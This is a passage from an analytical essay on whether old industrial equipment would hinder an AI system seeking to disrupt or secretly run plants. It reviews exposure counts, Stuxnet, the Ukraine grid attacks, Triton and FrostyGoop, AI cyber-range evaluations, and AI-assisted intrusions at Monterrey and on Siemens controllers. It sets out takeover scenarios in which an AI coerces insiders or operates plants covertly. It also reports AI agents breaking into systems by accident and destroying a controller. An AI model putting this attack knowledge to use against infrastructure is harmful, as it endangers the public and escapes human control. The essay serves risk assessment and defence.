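Researchers can also search for industrial equipment that is reachable from the public internet. In 2013, Zetter wrote about a researcher who had found 30,000 systems that anyone could access without a password, including two hydroelectric plants in New York.

Newer studies are more systematic, but they count different things. Rodda and Mavroudis searched a commercial index of internet-connected devices for 15 industrial protocols. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) counted the distinct internet addresses that the security company Bitsight saw each month. Censys counted hosts, meaning machines that answer at an address. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026), a joint study with Siemens and the Idaho National Laboratory, has the broadest count, which includes anything "OT-related".

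| Study | Period | What it counted | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rodda and Mavroudis | Published August 2025 | Devices using 15 protocols | 68,243 |
| Umbelino | 2025 | Addresses per month, 15 protocols | About 180,000 |
| Censys | Early 2026 | Hosts running industrial control services | About 134,000 |
| Palo Alto Networks | 2026 | "OT-related" devices | Nearly 20 million |

The largest estimate of exposure is about 290 times the smallest, so the definition of exposure matters far more than any recent change. Exposure seems to be roughly level. Umbelino found it flat for most of 2025, and Censys found a rise of about 4% since 2024. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) reports that exposure of four products Iranian hackers had targeted or shown interest in fell between June 2025 and March 2026, by 2.8% to 30.9% depending on the product. Palo Alto Networks reports a 332% increase,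 which is hard to reconcile with the other findings unless it was measuring something else.

*After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) examines why counts differ even for a single manufacturer's controllers. Censys found 3,891 American hosts in April 2026 and 2,945 on 30 July. Cheek's own company, Flare, found 1,610 around the later date. One site often has several hosts, so he estimates that the published counts overstate the number of installations by about half. More than a third of the hosts in the Censys data appeared to be cellular modems with a controller somewhere behind them. Some were decoys set up by security researchers to attract attackers, including 42 that all gave the same serial number. Cheek's best estimate is that between 1,600 and 2,100 American installations are reachable at any one time.

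Many of these devices are also online only some of the time. Cheek found 1,512 after exclusions in a single collection, but 2,810 over a month. Umbelino warns that a count taken over a long period can include the same device several times, because addresses change. Cheek could mostly rule that out for this manufacturer, since only 28 of 2,623 devices had appeared at more than one address. The monthly figure is probably the better guide to what an AI system could reach, because the system could wait for a device to come back online. An owner who checked once might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the site was isolated.

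Scans can miss the oldest equipment. Some controllers from the same manufacturer predate the protocol that everyone had been searching for. When Cheek searched for them separately, he found 41 in the United States, 34 of which were missing from the main data. The number is small, but it means the counts are least reliable for the machines that people tend to assume are offline.

About 70% of the hosts that Censys found were on consumer and mobile networks, where addresses are often registered to the phone company rather than the utility. A researcher who finds an exposed pump controller may therefore have no way to warn its owner. An AI system looking for a particular plant might likewise not know what it had found. Many exposed devices have little to do with waterworks or power stations. Around half of Umbelino's total comes from two protocols, and one of them is used mainly to manage commercial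 buildings.

Nobody knows how many industrial devices exist, so these counts can't be turned into a percentage. They also leave out plants that are connected only through a business network. A hundred thousand exposed devices is plenty for an AI system that needs to reach any one site, but that figure is little help in estimating its chance of reaching all ten sites on a chosen list.

### Stuxnet

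Natanz, Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant, had no connection to the internet, but malware known as Stuxnet still got in and sabotaged its centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. Most accounts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. According to Zetter, it probably first infected the plant in late 2007, and nobody discovered it until 2010. The attackers wanted to slow enrichment and buy time for diplomacy, so they did the damage gradually, while the engineers' screens showed normal readings. The engineers knew they were having trouble with the centrifuges but couldn't find the cause.

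The air gap made the attack slow and difficult. Zetter explains that the attackers needed an insider to bring the software in. They also built a set of centrifuges of the same design to test it on, and the whole effort probably took a state several years. Without a network connection to the plant, they couldn't watch the results and adjust, so they had to decide in advance what the software would do. To change the plan, they had to get a new version inside. In Ukraine in 2015, by contrast, attackers with a network connection sent commands in real time and cut off power to about a quarter of a million customers.

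Software has since become less dependent on live instructions. Zetter describes the code from another attack on Ukraine's grid, in 2016, as potentially able to issue commands by itself and adapt to the systems it found. But that code only had to cause a blackout. To run an isolated plant for months, an AI system would have to respond to faults, late deliveries and suspicious staff, and it would be hard to prepare for all of that beforehand. Stuxnet is good evidence that a determined state can cross an air gap to disrupt a plant, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone could operate one that way.

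Stuxnet's three years without detection only partly support the blind-spot claim, because its false readings would also have fooled engineers at a connected plant. Its discovery is better evidence. The attackers gave the second version too many ways to spread, and it reached computers far beyond Natanz before anyone identified it. It might have lasted longer if it had stayed inside the plant, where outside researchers had no access. CISA and ASD's ACSC include reduced visibility from outside among the risks of isolation. However, the attackers may have made Stuxnet spread so aggressively because they had no direct way in. If so, the air gap helped to expose them, and the same event also supports the brake claim.

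### People as the link across a gap

Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017), a detailed analysis of Stuxnet by a specialist in control-system security, argues that anyone who responded to Stuxnet by emphasising air gaps had failed to understand the attack. Yet CISA and ASD's ACSC still call physical isolation the most effective form of protection. These views conflict less than they seem to, because an air gap is very good at stopping an intruder who can only work through a network, and Langner was writing about attackers who could make use of people.

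The people who carried Stuxnet into Natanz may not have known they were doing so. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Langner's explanation that contractors with legitimate access had weaker security than the plant and eventually carried the software in on their own devices. Zetter describes an insider who secretly delivered it. Both accounts could be true, perhaps of different versions of the software. An AI system would have to persuade, pay or threaten an insider to deliver malware knowingly, but not a contractor who carried it in unwittingly.

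Research on AI persuasion is therefore relevant only to insiders who knowingly help. Experiments usually measure whether a conversation changes someone's opinion or leads them to take some small, legal action. Successful persuasion in these experiments is a reason not to rely on staff being hard to persuade, but it doesn't show that an AI system could get an engineer who has days to think it over and colleagues to consult to commit a serious crime at work. The AI system would also have to persuade one of the few people with access, rather than whoever was easiest to persuade.

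Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 people have access to a plant and that each of them, if approached, has a 1% chance of agreeing to help and a 5% chance of reporting the approach. An AI system that approached all 30 would have a 26% chance of recruiting at least one person and a 79% chance of being reported by at least one. A report would warn the plant, but it would help only if someone took it seriously.

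A contractor who didn't know anything was wrong would give the plant no warning. The plant would then depend on its checks of laptops and removable media, and on the security of every company that sends people in. An AI system that a contractor already used to prepare files for the plant would have an even easier time, because the contractor would carry those files across the gap as part of the job.

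## Specialised knowledge as a barrier to physical damage

An AI system that used a contractor's laptop to get a file into an isolated plant would still have to know what to put in the file. Access to a controller lets an intruder change what it does, but to get a particular physical result, the intruder also has to know what the controller is wired to, how the plant will react and which safety devices will intervene.

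The Emma Street Well in Guelph shows the problem on a small scale. An attacker who could send its PLC any command would still have to work out which one runs the pump, and if the pump ran when the water was low, an interlock would soon stop it. Switching the pump off probably wouldn't leave anyone without water. The well supplies about 3 million litres a day, only 22 litres for each of the 140,000 people on the system, and the city has other sources and water towers.

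### From access to control

*Helping IT and OT Defenders Collaborate* (2019) divides an attack on a physical process into five stages, including access, discovery, control and damage. Discovery and control can take months or years after the intruder gets in. The operators' best chance of catching the intruder before any damage is to notice strange behaviour in the plant during that time. However, IT security staff typically don't understand the physical process and plant operators don't fully understand the IT, so each group can miss signs that the other would recognise.

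Hackers have sometimes gained very widespread access without causing any physical effect. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that Russian intelligence officers installed malware on more than 17,000 devices, including controllers at power and energy companies. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE Analyzing the Threat to Electric Grid Operations* (2017) cites estimates of over 2,000 affected sites and reports no disruption at any of them. The hackers may not have wanted to cause any, since Dragos considers the campaign pure espionage. But Dragos also describes the data they collected as the sort one would use to design a later attack on each specific target, so they apparently still had most of the design work to do.

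That work is hard to reuse because sites differ so much. According to Dragos, two substations owned by the same company can be almost entirely different, depending on who made the equipment, how engineers installed it and what the site does. Dragos adds that access to the operators' screens is often not enough to cause physical damage, although the screens are useful for learning about the plant.

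### Kyiv, December 2016

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, malware cut off a transmission substation near Kyiv. Maschmeyer estimates in *The Subversive Trilemma* that the 202.9 megawatts lost were enough for around 600,000 Ukrainian households. Staff switched to manual control and restored all power within 75 minutes, while most of the city was asleep.

The hackers, a group called Sandworm with links to Russian military intelligence, had worked towards this for 31 months by Maschmeyer's count. That seems to include the 19 months they spent on an earlier blackout in western Ukraine in 2015. He attributes 14 of those 19 months to learning how to operate the equipment after they had reached it, which is probably an upper limit because they may have spent part of that time waiting for a good moment to attack.

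The hackers who caused a 75-minute power outage in Ukraine seem to have wanted to do much more. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* describes a 2019 reassessment by Joe Slowik, then a researcher at Dragos. He concluded that the hackers had tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before excess current can damage it. This part of the attack failed because of errors in the code. They had also targeted hundreds of control systems but reached fewer than they intended.

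Slowik thought physical damage could have extended the outage to months or longer, but he wasn't sure the attack would have caused such damage even if the code had worked, because the grid has other safeguards. Two years earlier, Dragos had expected the same malware to cause outages of hours or perhaps a few days, even if someone used it at several sites at once. If specialists who could examine the code differed this much, the hackers probably didn't know what would happen either.

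A more careful programmer might have avoided the coding errors, so they are weak evidence about what a capable AI system would achieve. The uncertainty about the other safeguards is a more lasting obstacle because it comes from the grid, and better code wouldn't remove it.

Using the knowledge a second time also took much less effort. *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Maschmeyer, 2024) reports that Sandworm prepared another operation against Ukraine's grid in 2022 in only two months, and argues that what the group had learned in 2015 and 2016 made this possible. It isn't clear whether the 2022 operation caused an outage, because Russian missiles were hitting the grid at the same time.

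Hackers can also pass such knowledge on by building it into software. Dragos' *Evolution of ICS Attacks and the Prospects for Future Disruptive Events* describes a pattern in which hackers get in with ordinary techniques and use specialised software only for the final, disruptive stage. Someone who understands the industry writes that software, and a less skilled person can then run it. Dragos thought the 2016 malware would work on other European grids immediately and on North American ones after small changes. It didn't expect the same for other industries, where the hackers would have to learn a different physical process.

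### Triton, 2017

Petro Rabigh is a 3,000-acre refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. In June 2017, one of its safety controllers shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. According to a 2019 E&E News investigation, specialists from the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, ran tests on site, took the controller back to their lab and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

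On 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the plant again. The engineers in the control room had seen nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time investigators looked further and found malware, later named Triton, in at least six safety controllers. The plant stayed down for more than a week.

According to the indictment that the U.S. Department of Justice unsealed in 2022, the intruders wanted to disable the safety systems while everything appeared normal, which would have let them cause damage and injure people nearby. Instead, their malware caused a fault, and the safety systems triggered both shutdowns. No court has tested these allegations. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), an American defence analysis, adds that the safe shutdown in August came after a check on the controller's code failed.

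The intruders had tailored Triton to the exact controller model and software version at the plant, and a Schneider Electric director credited them with "unlimited resources". They still couldn't predict how the safety controllers would react to the altered code. Safety controllers are especially hard to tamper with unnoticed, because their makers design them to stop the plant when something is wrong.

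But the first shutdown didn't reveal the intruders. For almost two months, the people who knew the equipment best thought it was a malfunction. This fits the blind-spot claim, even though the plant was modern and well staffed. The attack was missed because safety systems also trip when there is no attack, and an engineer who finds one tripped will naturally look for a broken part, not because the plant lacked logs or patches.

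The case can also be read another way, because the intruders accidentally caused two shutdowns at one of the largest plants of its kind in the world, which would have been a success for somebody who only wanted to stop production. E&E News also reports that they had got into the main control system and could have seized the rest of the plant, so what happened next depended partly on their restraint.

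### FrostyGoop, 2024

In January 2024, a cyberattack disrupted a heating company in Lviv, in western Ukraine, while the temperature was below freezing. Dragos, which had details from Ukraine's security service, says the facility supplied over 600 apartment buildings and the problem took almost two days to fix. That April, Dragos discovered FrostyGoop, the malware it believes the attackers used.

The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter* gives a milder account from Ukraine's security service, which mentioned more than 600 households, not buildings, and said that the company quickly restored service. An apartment building can hold dozens of households, so the number of people affected could be from a couple of thousand to tens of thousands. The security service may have wanted to play down the attack, and Dragos sells protection against such attacks.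 The Record also says only that the attackers "likely" used this malware.

The FrostyGoop attack was basic. The attackers sent commands to heating controllers over Modbus, an old protocol that is now an industry standard, and the controllers then gave inaccurate measurements and malfunctioned. Axios' *A malware strain is threatening critical services* (2024) notes that FrostyGoop's messages look legitimate to the devices that receive them, and that the malware could disrupt every sector of critical infrastructure. CyberScoop's *Simple ‘FrostyGoop’ malware responsible for turning off Ukrainians’ heat in January attack* treats the attack as a sign that industrial systems are becoming easier to target.

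If Dragos is right about the two days, this simple attack left people without a basic service for far longer than the elaborate one in Kyiv. The length of an outage depends heavily on how fast staff can restore service, and Kyiv's grid operator had learned from the previous year's attack.

### How much knowledge each aim requires

These cases fit a rough scale of how much knowledge an attacker needs. Stopping a process takes little, because most changes to a working process make it worse and many stop it. Making the process do one particular thing takes much more knowledge, and keeping it doing that while staff try to fix it takes more still.

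| Aim | What the intruder needs to know | What happened when people tried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop some process | That a wrong command will upset it | Lviv lost heating for up to two days |
| Stop a chosen process | Which equipment it depends on | Kyiv lost power for 75 minutes |
| Break the equipment | How it fails and what protects it | The attempt on Kyiv's relays failed |
| Alter a process without anyone noticing | What the staff and safety devices treat as normal | Triton set off two shutdowns |

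Stuxnet broke equipment and went unnoticed for a long time. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) points out that this took a great deal of specialised knowledge, and that catastrophic failure would have been an easier goal than the subtle one its makers chose. In a presentation on such attacks, Carhart (2023) lists another successful one, at a steel mill. Germany's information security agency reported in 2014 that knowledgeable attackers had caused "massive damage" there. Very little else about that attack is public.

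Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy, explains this pattern more generally. He argues that hackers face a trade-off between speed, the intensity of the effect and control over it, so getting more of one or two usually means giving up some of the rest. Russian hackers' behaviour since the 2022 invasion fits this. Maschmeyer found that, under the time pressure of war, they mostly abandoned elaborate sabotage like the earlier grid attacks and used simple programs that wipe computers.

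The trade-off holds only for a given level of skill, as he acknowledges. An AI system much more skilled than Sandworm might achieve a more intense and better-controlled effect in the same time. It would probably still find causing blackouts easier than running a power station, but we can't infer from that whether it could run one.

Running a plant in secret is demanding partly because the operator has to avoid noticeable mistakes every day, whereas an intruder who only wants a blackout has to succeed once. If, for illustration, an AI system secretly running a plant had a 1% chance of making a noticeable mistake each day, it would have about a 37% chance of getting through 100 days without one, and less than a 3% chance of getting through a year.

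This record is too short and incomplete to rely on heavily. Dragos' *How to Protect Against FrostyGoop* counts FrostyGoop as only the ninth known piece of malware built for industrial control systems, and any attack that nobody recognised is missing from the record. If the Triton intruders had fixed their mistake after June, the engineers at Petro Rabigh might still think they once had a faulty controller. Precise attacks are the most likely to be mistaken for ordinary wear, so they may succeed more often than the known cases suggest.

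### Obscurity as protection

The claim that old equipment acts as a brake depends partly on that equipment being obscure. Many security specialists think obscurity is poor protection. Manufacturers publish manuals for their controllers and sell the same product families to waterworks, breweries and power stations. Old protocols accept any well-formed command. The underlying engineering also doesn't vary much. Dragos notes that the electrical engineering and the overall process of running a grid are largely the same across countries, even where the vendors and protocols differ.

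Obscurity also used to protect equipment, because rare systems weren't worth the trouble of learning to attack. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint says in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) that there might be only 12 of a given system in the world, so a hacker who spent months studying one might never be able to use the work again. With a language model, he says, the same effort takes "$3 and three minutes". Harry Thomas, the founder of another security company, says in the same article that AI gives hackers knowledge they might once have had to get from an engineer who understood the system.

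Both men sell security, and although three minutes is surely enough to read about a device, it is surely too short to control a refinery. Still, it seems right that rarity no longer discourages attackers if studying a rare controller costs almost nothing. Wieczorek adds that defenders also benefit because they can now afford custom protection for those 12 systems.

*AI and the Hydra Effect* (2025), an opinion piece in Small Wars Journal, argues that obscurity also fails because once somebody has publicly shown a weakness in one piece of old equipment, anyone can use it as a template elsewhere. This is persuasive for disruption, since a template for getting into a certain controller works wherever that controller is used, but what happens next depends on what the controller is connected to.

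### What nobody wrote down

An intruder using an old protocol that accepts any command still has to know which command will have the intended effect. A manual describes how the controller works when it leaves the factory. It won't show that an electrician swapped two wires during a repair in 1998, or that the operators at one site ignore a particular alarm because it goes off whenever it rains.

Evidence from Guelph supports both sides of this argument. Nasby's published account of the Emma well includes the conditions that trip its interlocks, so an outsider can learn a lot about the well without touching the network. But the well had undocumented wiring, so an intruder would have needed some information that was available only in the building.

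An intruder can learn some of this knowledge from inside the control system. The controller's program and the operators' screens show what the designers intended, and months of readings show how the plant behaves. An AI system could study many plants at once, so the variety among sites might add a lot of work without adding much time. Readings would be less useful for rare situations. If a backup pump has started only twice in ten years, the records contain two examples of what happens next. Manual fixes, such as an operator freeing a sticking valve with a wrench, may not be recorded at all.

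AI systems could try to fill those gaps by trial and error, as Cotra suggested they might when learning to run chip factories. That is reasonable in a factory they already control, but in somebody else's plant every error gives the staff a chance to notice the intrusion. Errors eventually exposed the Triton intruders in this way. Stuxnet's makers could practise on their own centrifuges because they knew the design. Building a copy of a waterworks would be much harder if even its owner doesn't have accurate drawings.

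Missing records also cause problems for the owner. Staff who don't know exactly how their plant is wired will find it harder to tell sabotage from a fault and to restore the plant afterwards. Owners therefore have good reasons to write everything down, and upgrades often require it. The upgrade at Emma made the station easier to maintain, but it also meant that anyone who obtained the drawings could understand the station more easily.

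## What AI systems have done with industrial equipment

An AI system might be able to work out what a plant's controllers do without the plant's drawings. In laboratory tests from August 2026, AI agents used trial and error to find which values in an unfamiliar controller ran a simulated tank or heater. There is much less evidence from working plants. Hackers have used AI to find industrial equipment and to write scripts for attacking it, but the investigators who described two such cases in 2026 reported no physical damage.

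### Simulated plants

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built practice networks called cyber ranges, where a model must link many steps into a complete attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Another, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology (OT). In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It didn't finish Cooling Tower, but because it got stuck in an ordinary IT part of the range, AISI did not take the failure as a sign that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

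AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts the following month and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it describes as its best at cyber tasks up to that point. The May result therefore probably understates what AI systems can do now.

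With only three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high rate. At 30% per attempt, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success.

That calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, which was true on AISI's ranges. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alert carried no penalty. If, to use an invented figure, half of all failed attempts at a real plant led staff to remove the intruder for good, the chance of ever succeeding would be about 46%, however many times the intruder was willing to try.

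There is some evidence from defended networks, but only from office networks. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight imitation company networks, some with decoy machines and security software. The best AI system completed 31.7% of the tasks that involved spreading through these networks, or 46.3% with detailed hints. Agents sometimes altered their attacks to get past the security software, but they also fell for decoys and left warning signs. AISI ran agents in a test copy of its own systems, and one of its simpler alerting products flagged none of their activity. A plant with similar or weaker monitoring might also miss an agent's failed attempts.

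AISI also tracks how long a cyber task models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that the length models could handle with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase per year, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since exceeded both trends. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and these two models complete almost all of the long tasks, so the test can no longer measure their limit. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. None of them resembles learning to operate Ukrainian grid equipment, which may have taken Sandworm 14 months, so the trend is better evidence about getting into a plant than about controlling one.

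Developers can restrict access to their strongest models, but that may not keep similar capabilities out of reach for long enough to matter much. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify and which developers can't monitor or withdraw. The best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open-weight model would match the Cooling Tower result around the end of 2026, although AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. Repeated attempts would also be cheap, since a full run on one of the ranges cost an estimated $46 with the best open-weight model.

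Defenders have also used AI to attack a simulated water treatment plant. Security staff who want to test their defences against a known attack first have to rebuild it, which can take weeks. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed an agent based on Claude that turns a written description of an attack into working steps. In a test on the simulated plant, the agent rebuilt an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours, according to the laboratory's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

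The comparison with weeks is PNNL's own estimate. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that the researchers had built tools for Claude in advance. When one of those tools failed, Claude switched to a different known method without help. The test, in summer 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, which is now well behind the best models.

In the PNNL test, someone else had already worked out what to do to the plant, so the result is evidence about how quickly an AI agent can build an attack, not about whether it understands a plant well enough to devise one. That speed could still weaken the knowledge barrier indirectly. An agent that can turn a written description into a working attack would make a detailed incident report nearly as useful to hackers as shared software, at least against a similar plant.

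### Real controllers in the laboratory

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) tests more directly whether AI agents can learn an unfamiliar control system. It connected four commercial PLCs to computer simulations of four processes, including a heater and a set of linked tanks. An AI agent had an hour and up to 100 actions to push the process into a harmful state and hold it there for 30 seconds. The agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process and some live readings, but not the controller's program or a list of which stored value ran which piece of equipment. It also had to work out how to communicate with the controller.

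Five models each had three tries at every combination of controller and process, 240 runs in total. They succeeded in 75, or 31%. GPT 5.5 did far better than the others, succeeding in 38 of its 48 runs and at least once in every combination.

Most failures happened at one of two points. In 98 runs, the agent never managed to read any data from the controller. In another 62, it changed a value that mattered to the process but couldn't hold the process in the target state long enough. GPT 5.5 reached the goal in 38 of the 40 runs where it changed such a value, compared with 37 of 97 for the other four models combined. Some of the gap between models may reflect refusals, which Zhou and colleagues counted as failures.

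Zhou and colleagues conclude that capable agents can now learn during an attack much of what human attackers used to need to know about a specific target beforehand. That seems right for processes this small. This conclusion also answers part of the argument from undocumented wiring, because an agent that can try a value and see what moves doesn't need a wiring diagram.

In a separate comparison, more detailed readings from the process raised the agents' success rate after a relevant change from 44% to 64%. This creates a problem for plant owners, because their staff need the same readings to notice when something is wrong. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping detailed readings available to operators without automatically letting everyone who can see them make changes.

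The test was much easier than a real plant. Each run involved one controller, whereas Guelph's water system has about 55. The agents started with a network connection to the controller, and their instructions included general advice on testing changes carefully. The process descriptions were accurate, but an old plant's documents may not be. The models may also have read about the linked tanks in training, since they are a laboratory exercise that an engineering journal described in 2000. However, the models did worst on this process.

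Nobody was watching the simulated plants, either. At Petro Rabigh, the intruders' mistakes shut down part of a refinery, but in these tests a mistake only used up one of the agent's 100 actions. GPT 5.5's successful runs typically took 38 actions to reach the goal. Many of those might set off an alarm in a staffed control room but might not matter at an unstaffed pump station at night. Each of these runs lasted an hour at most, and Guelph allows two hours for a response at night.

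AI agents also do well on industrial security puzzles. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes one that ranked in the top ten of a 48-hour contest with more than 1,000 teams. The contest tested skills such as analysing malware and examining network records, which defenders need as much as attackers do. However, mistakes in a contest don't damage equipment, as they can in a working plant.

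In September 2026, the security company Forescout published an account of its attempt to adapt an existing attack on one model of industrial controller to a similar model. The researchers gave Claude the original attack, a copy of the second controller's software and a real controller to test on. The final stage of getting the attack to work took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in usage fees. Claude spent much of that time on false leads, and a researcher had to redirect it and help with the analysis. Daniel dos Santos, who leads research at Forescout, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI had needed help with both what to exploit and how to exploit it.

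Once the attack worked, Claude wrote two harmless demonstrations of it in 12 minutes. The researchers then asked for a tool to command the controller remotely. While testing one version, Claude overwrote part of the controller's permanent memory and destroyed the device.

Forescout concedes that its researcher, working alone, might have done the job faster and more cheaply, without breaking the controller. But Forescout used Claude Opus 4.6 when stronger models already existed. It also chose a difficult route, since an attacker can often send ordinary commands without altering the device's internal software, as the agents in Zhou and colleagues' tests did.

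Destroying a controller might count as success for an AI system trying to stop a pump, but a system trying to run the pump would lose its only means of doing so and alert the staff. It could practise on spare controllers first, but somebody would have to buy them and plug them in. If the manufacturer stopped selling that controller long ago, finding a spare might take a while.

### Intrusions at working plants

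Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown hacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the hacker's materials and asked Dragos to help with the utility's part of the case. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them AI-written scripts.

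The hacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that connects the office systems to industrial ones. Nobody had told it anything about industrial equipment, but it recognised the server as a valuable target and a likely route to the utility's machinery. It studied the manufacturer's documentation, put together a list of possible passwords and tried them. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the hacker got into the industrial systems.

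Dragos concluded that AI had made operational technology (OT) more visible to a hacker already in the office network but had added no new industrial capability. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) goes further, arguing that most attackers lack process knowledge and that a model which can explain the importance of an industrial gateway supplies "exactly the ingredient that has been rationing this class of attack".

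Dragos' interpretation fits the evidence better, because recognising a gateway takes different knowledge from damaging a plant. Help Net Security's own example of process knowledge comes from an attack on an Israeli food producer, where the intruder had to understand how refrigeration compressors fail in order to destroy them. Claude worked out what a server was for, but knowing that isn't enough to work out which of Monterrey's pumps to stop or what would happen in the pipes afterwards.

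Help Net Security also describes malware aimed at Israeli water plants that deleted itself because of a coding error. AI might well have fixed that error, since in Monterrey Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for use inside the network and kept revising it as parts failed. But the water malware also lacked the code that would have changed how the equipment ran. Writing that code would have required some knowledge of the plants, or an agent that could learn about them once it was inside.

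The Monterrey case somewhat supports the brake claim. Claude found the gateway because it was on the office network, and a controller with no connection to that network wouldn't have appeared in the survey. A good enough password stopped the attack. The case is less encouraging for owners who hope to notice an intruder in time. Dragos says that Claude identified the gateway within hours of the hacker getting into the network, and that a person would normally take considerably longer.

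On 19 August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (advisory AA26-231A), about hackers who were using AI to write scripts targeting Siemens controllers in American plants. The scripts imitate legitimate monitoring tools and can read and change what is stored in a controller. The agencies assess that the hackers were probably exploring their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The advisory lists equipment damage and safety incidents as possible consequences but doesn't report that either had happened.

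The agencies say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write such scripts, but they don't quantify the reduction. The controllers most at risk were already vulnerable, since many were reachable from the internet and some still had default passwords or hardly any protection. The scripts relied on public information about the controllers, so the hackers apparently didn't need rare knowledge to get this far. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, says the real lesson is to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. He sells products for that purpose, but the Monterrey case also supports his advice.

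Hackers have caused more physical disruption with simpler methods. A few weeks before Forescout's report, suspected Iran-linked hackers attacked water utilities in 12 US states, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They changed passwords and temporarily left operators unable to monitor their systems. Some utilities briefly suspended water service, and others had sewage floods. Nothing in that account suggests the hackers needed AI.

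### AI acting without instructions

In a takeover, an AI system would choose its own targets. A person started the attack in all of these cases, but how much people helped afterwards varied a great deal.

| Case | What was real | Who chose the target | Human help during the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling Tower (AISI) | Nothing physical | Researchers | None reported |
| Rebuilt waterworks attack (PNNL) | Nothing physical | Researchers | A description of the attack and ready-made tools |
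| Controller tests (Zhou and colleagues) | The controllers | Researchers | None after the initial instructions |
| Adapted attack (Forescout) | The controller | Researchers | Frequent |
| Monterrey (Dragos) | The whole utility | A hacker, then partly Claude | Instructions from the hacker |
| Siemens scripts (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) | Working plants | Hackers | Hackers ran the campaign |

The two cases with the least human help took place on simulated plants. An attack takes the same skills whether a researcher or the AI system itself chooses the goal, so these cases are the best evidence of what an AI system could do alone, though they are no evidence that it would want to attack.

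The Monterrey break-in comes closest to an AI system choosing an industrial target. Dragos says Claude identified the gateway and looked for ways past it independently, while Help Net Security says the hacker told Claude to attack the gateway. In both accounts, Claude was helping with a break-in that someone had requested, and it pointed out something useful along the way. An AI system targeting a waterworks for its own reasons would presumably be at least as good at finding one.

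In one of the accidental break-ins by AI agents during testing, OpenAI models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OT-ISAC, a group where industrial operators share threat information, found no confirmed targeting of industrial systems in that incident. This isn't very reassuring, because a model trying to do well on an evaluation would have had little reason to look for such systems.

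An AI system acting alone might also benefit from earlier intrusions. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model that used the progress a different model had already made against the same target, which saved time and money. If the hackers in the August advisory have left tools or altered settings in American plants, an AI system that later found those tools or settings could skip some of the work.

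### How much of the knowledge barrier is left

AI systems have made the most progress with documented knowledge. Claude could recognise an industrial gateway because manufacturers describe their products publicly, and the scripts targeting Siemens controllers also used public information. Both cases support the view that obscurity is poor protection, which weakens the claim that legacy infrastructure would slow an AI seeking to cause disruption.

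Zhou and colleagues' tests suggest that an agent can also learn some unwritten knowledge, at least when it can see the effects of its changes. The tests provide much less evidence about effects that are slow, rare or invisible in the readings. An agent can learn in minutes which value opens a valve, but not how a town's water demand changes between January and July. Holding a simulated tank at the wrong level for 30 seconds is also much easier than running a waterworks for months.

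A better test of operation would last for weeks, give the agent drawings that contain mistakes, and have experienced operators working against it. If agents still did well, the argument that old plants are too peculiar for an outsider to run would be very weak. If they did badly, researchers would need to know whether the agents had misunderstood the plant or the operators had caught them, since better models might understand the plant and still be caught.

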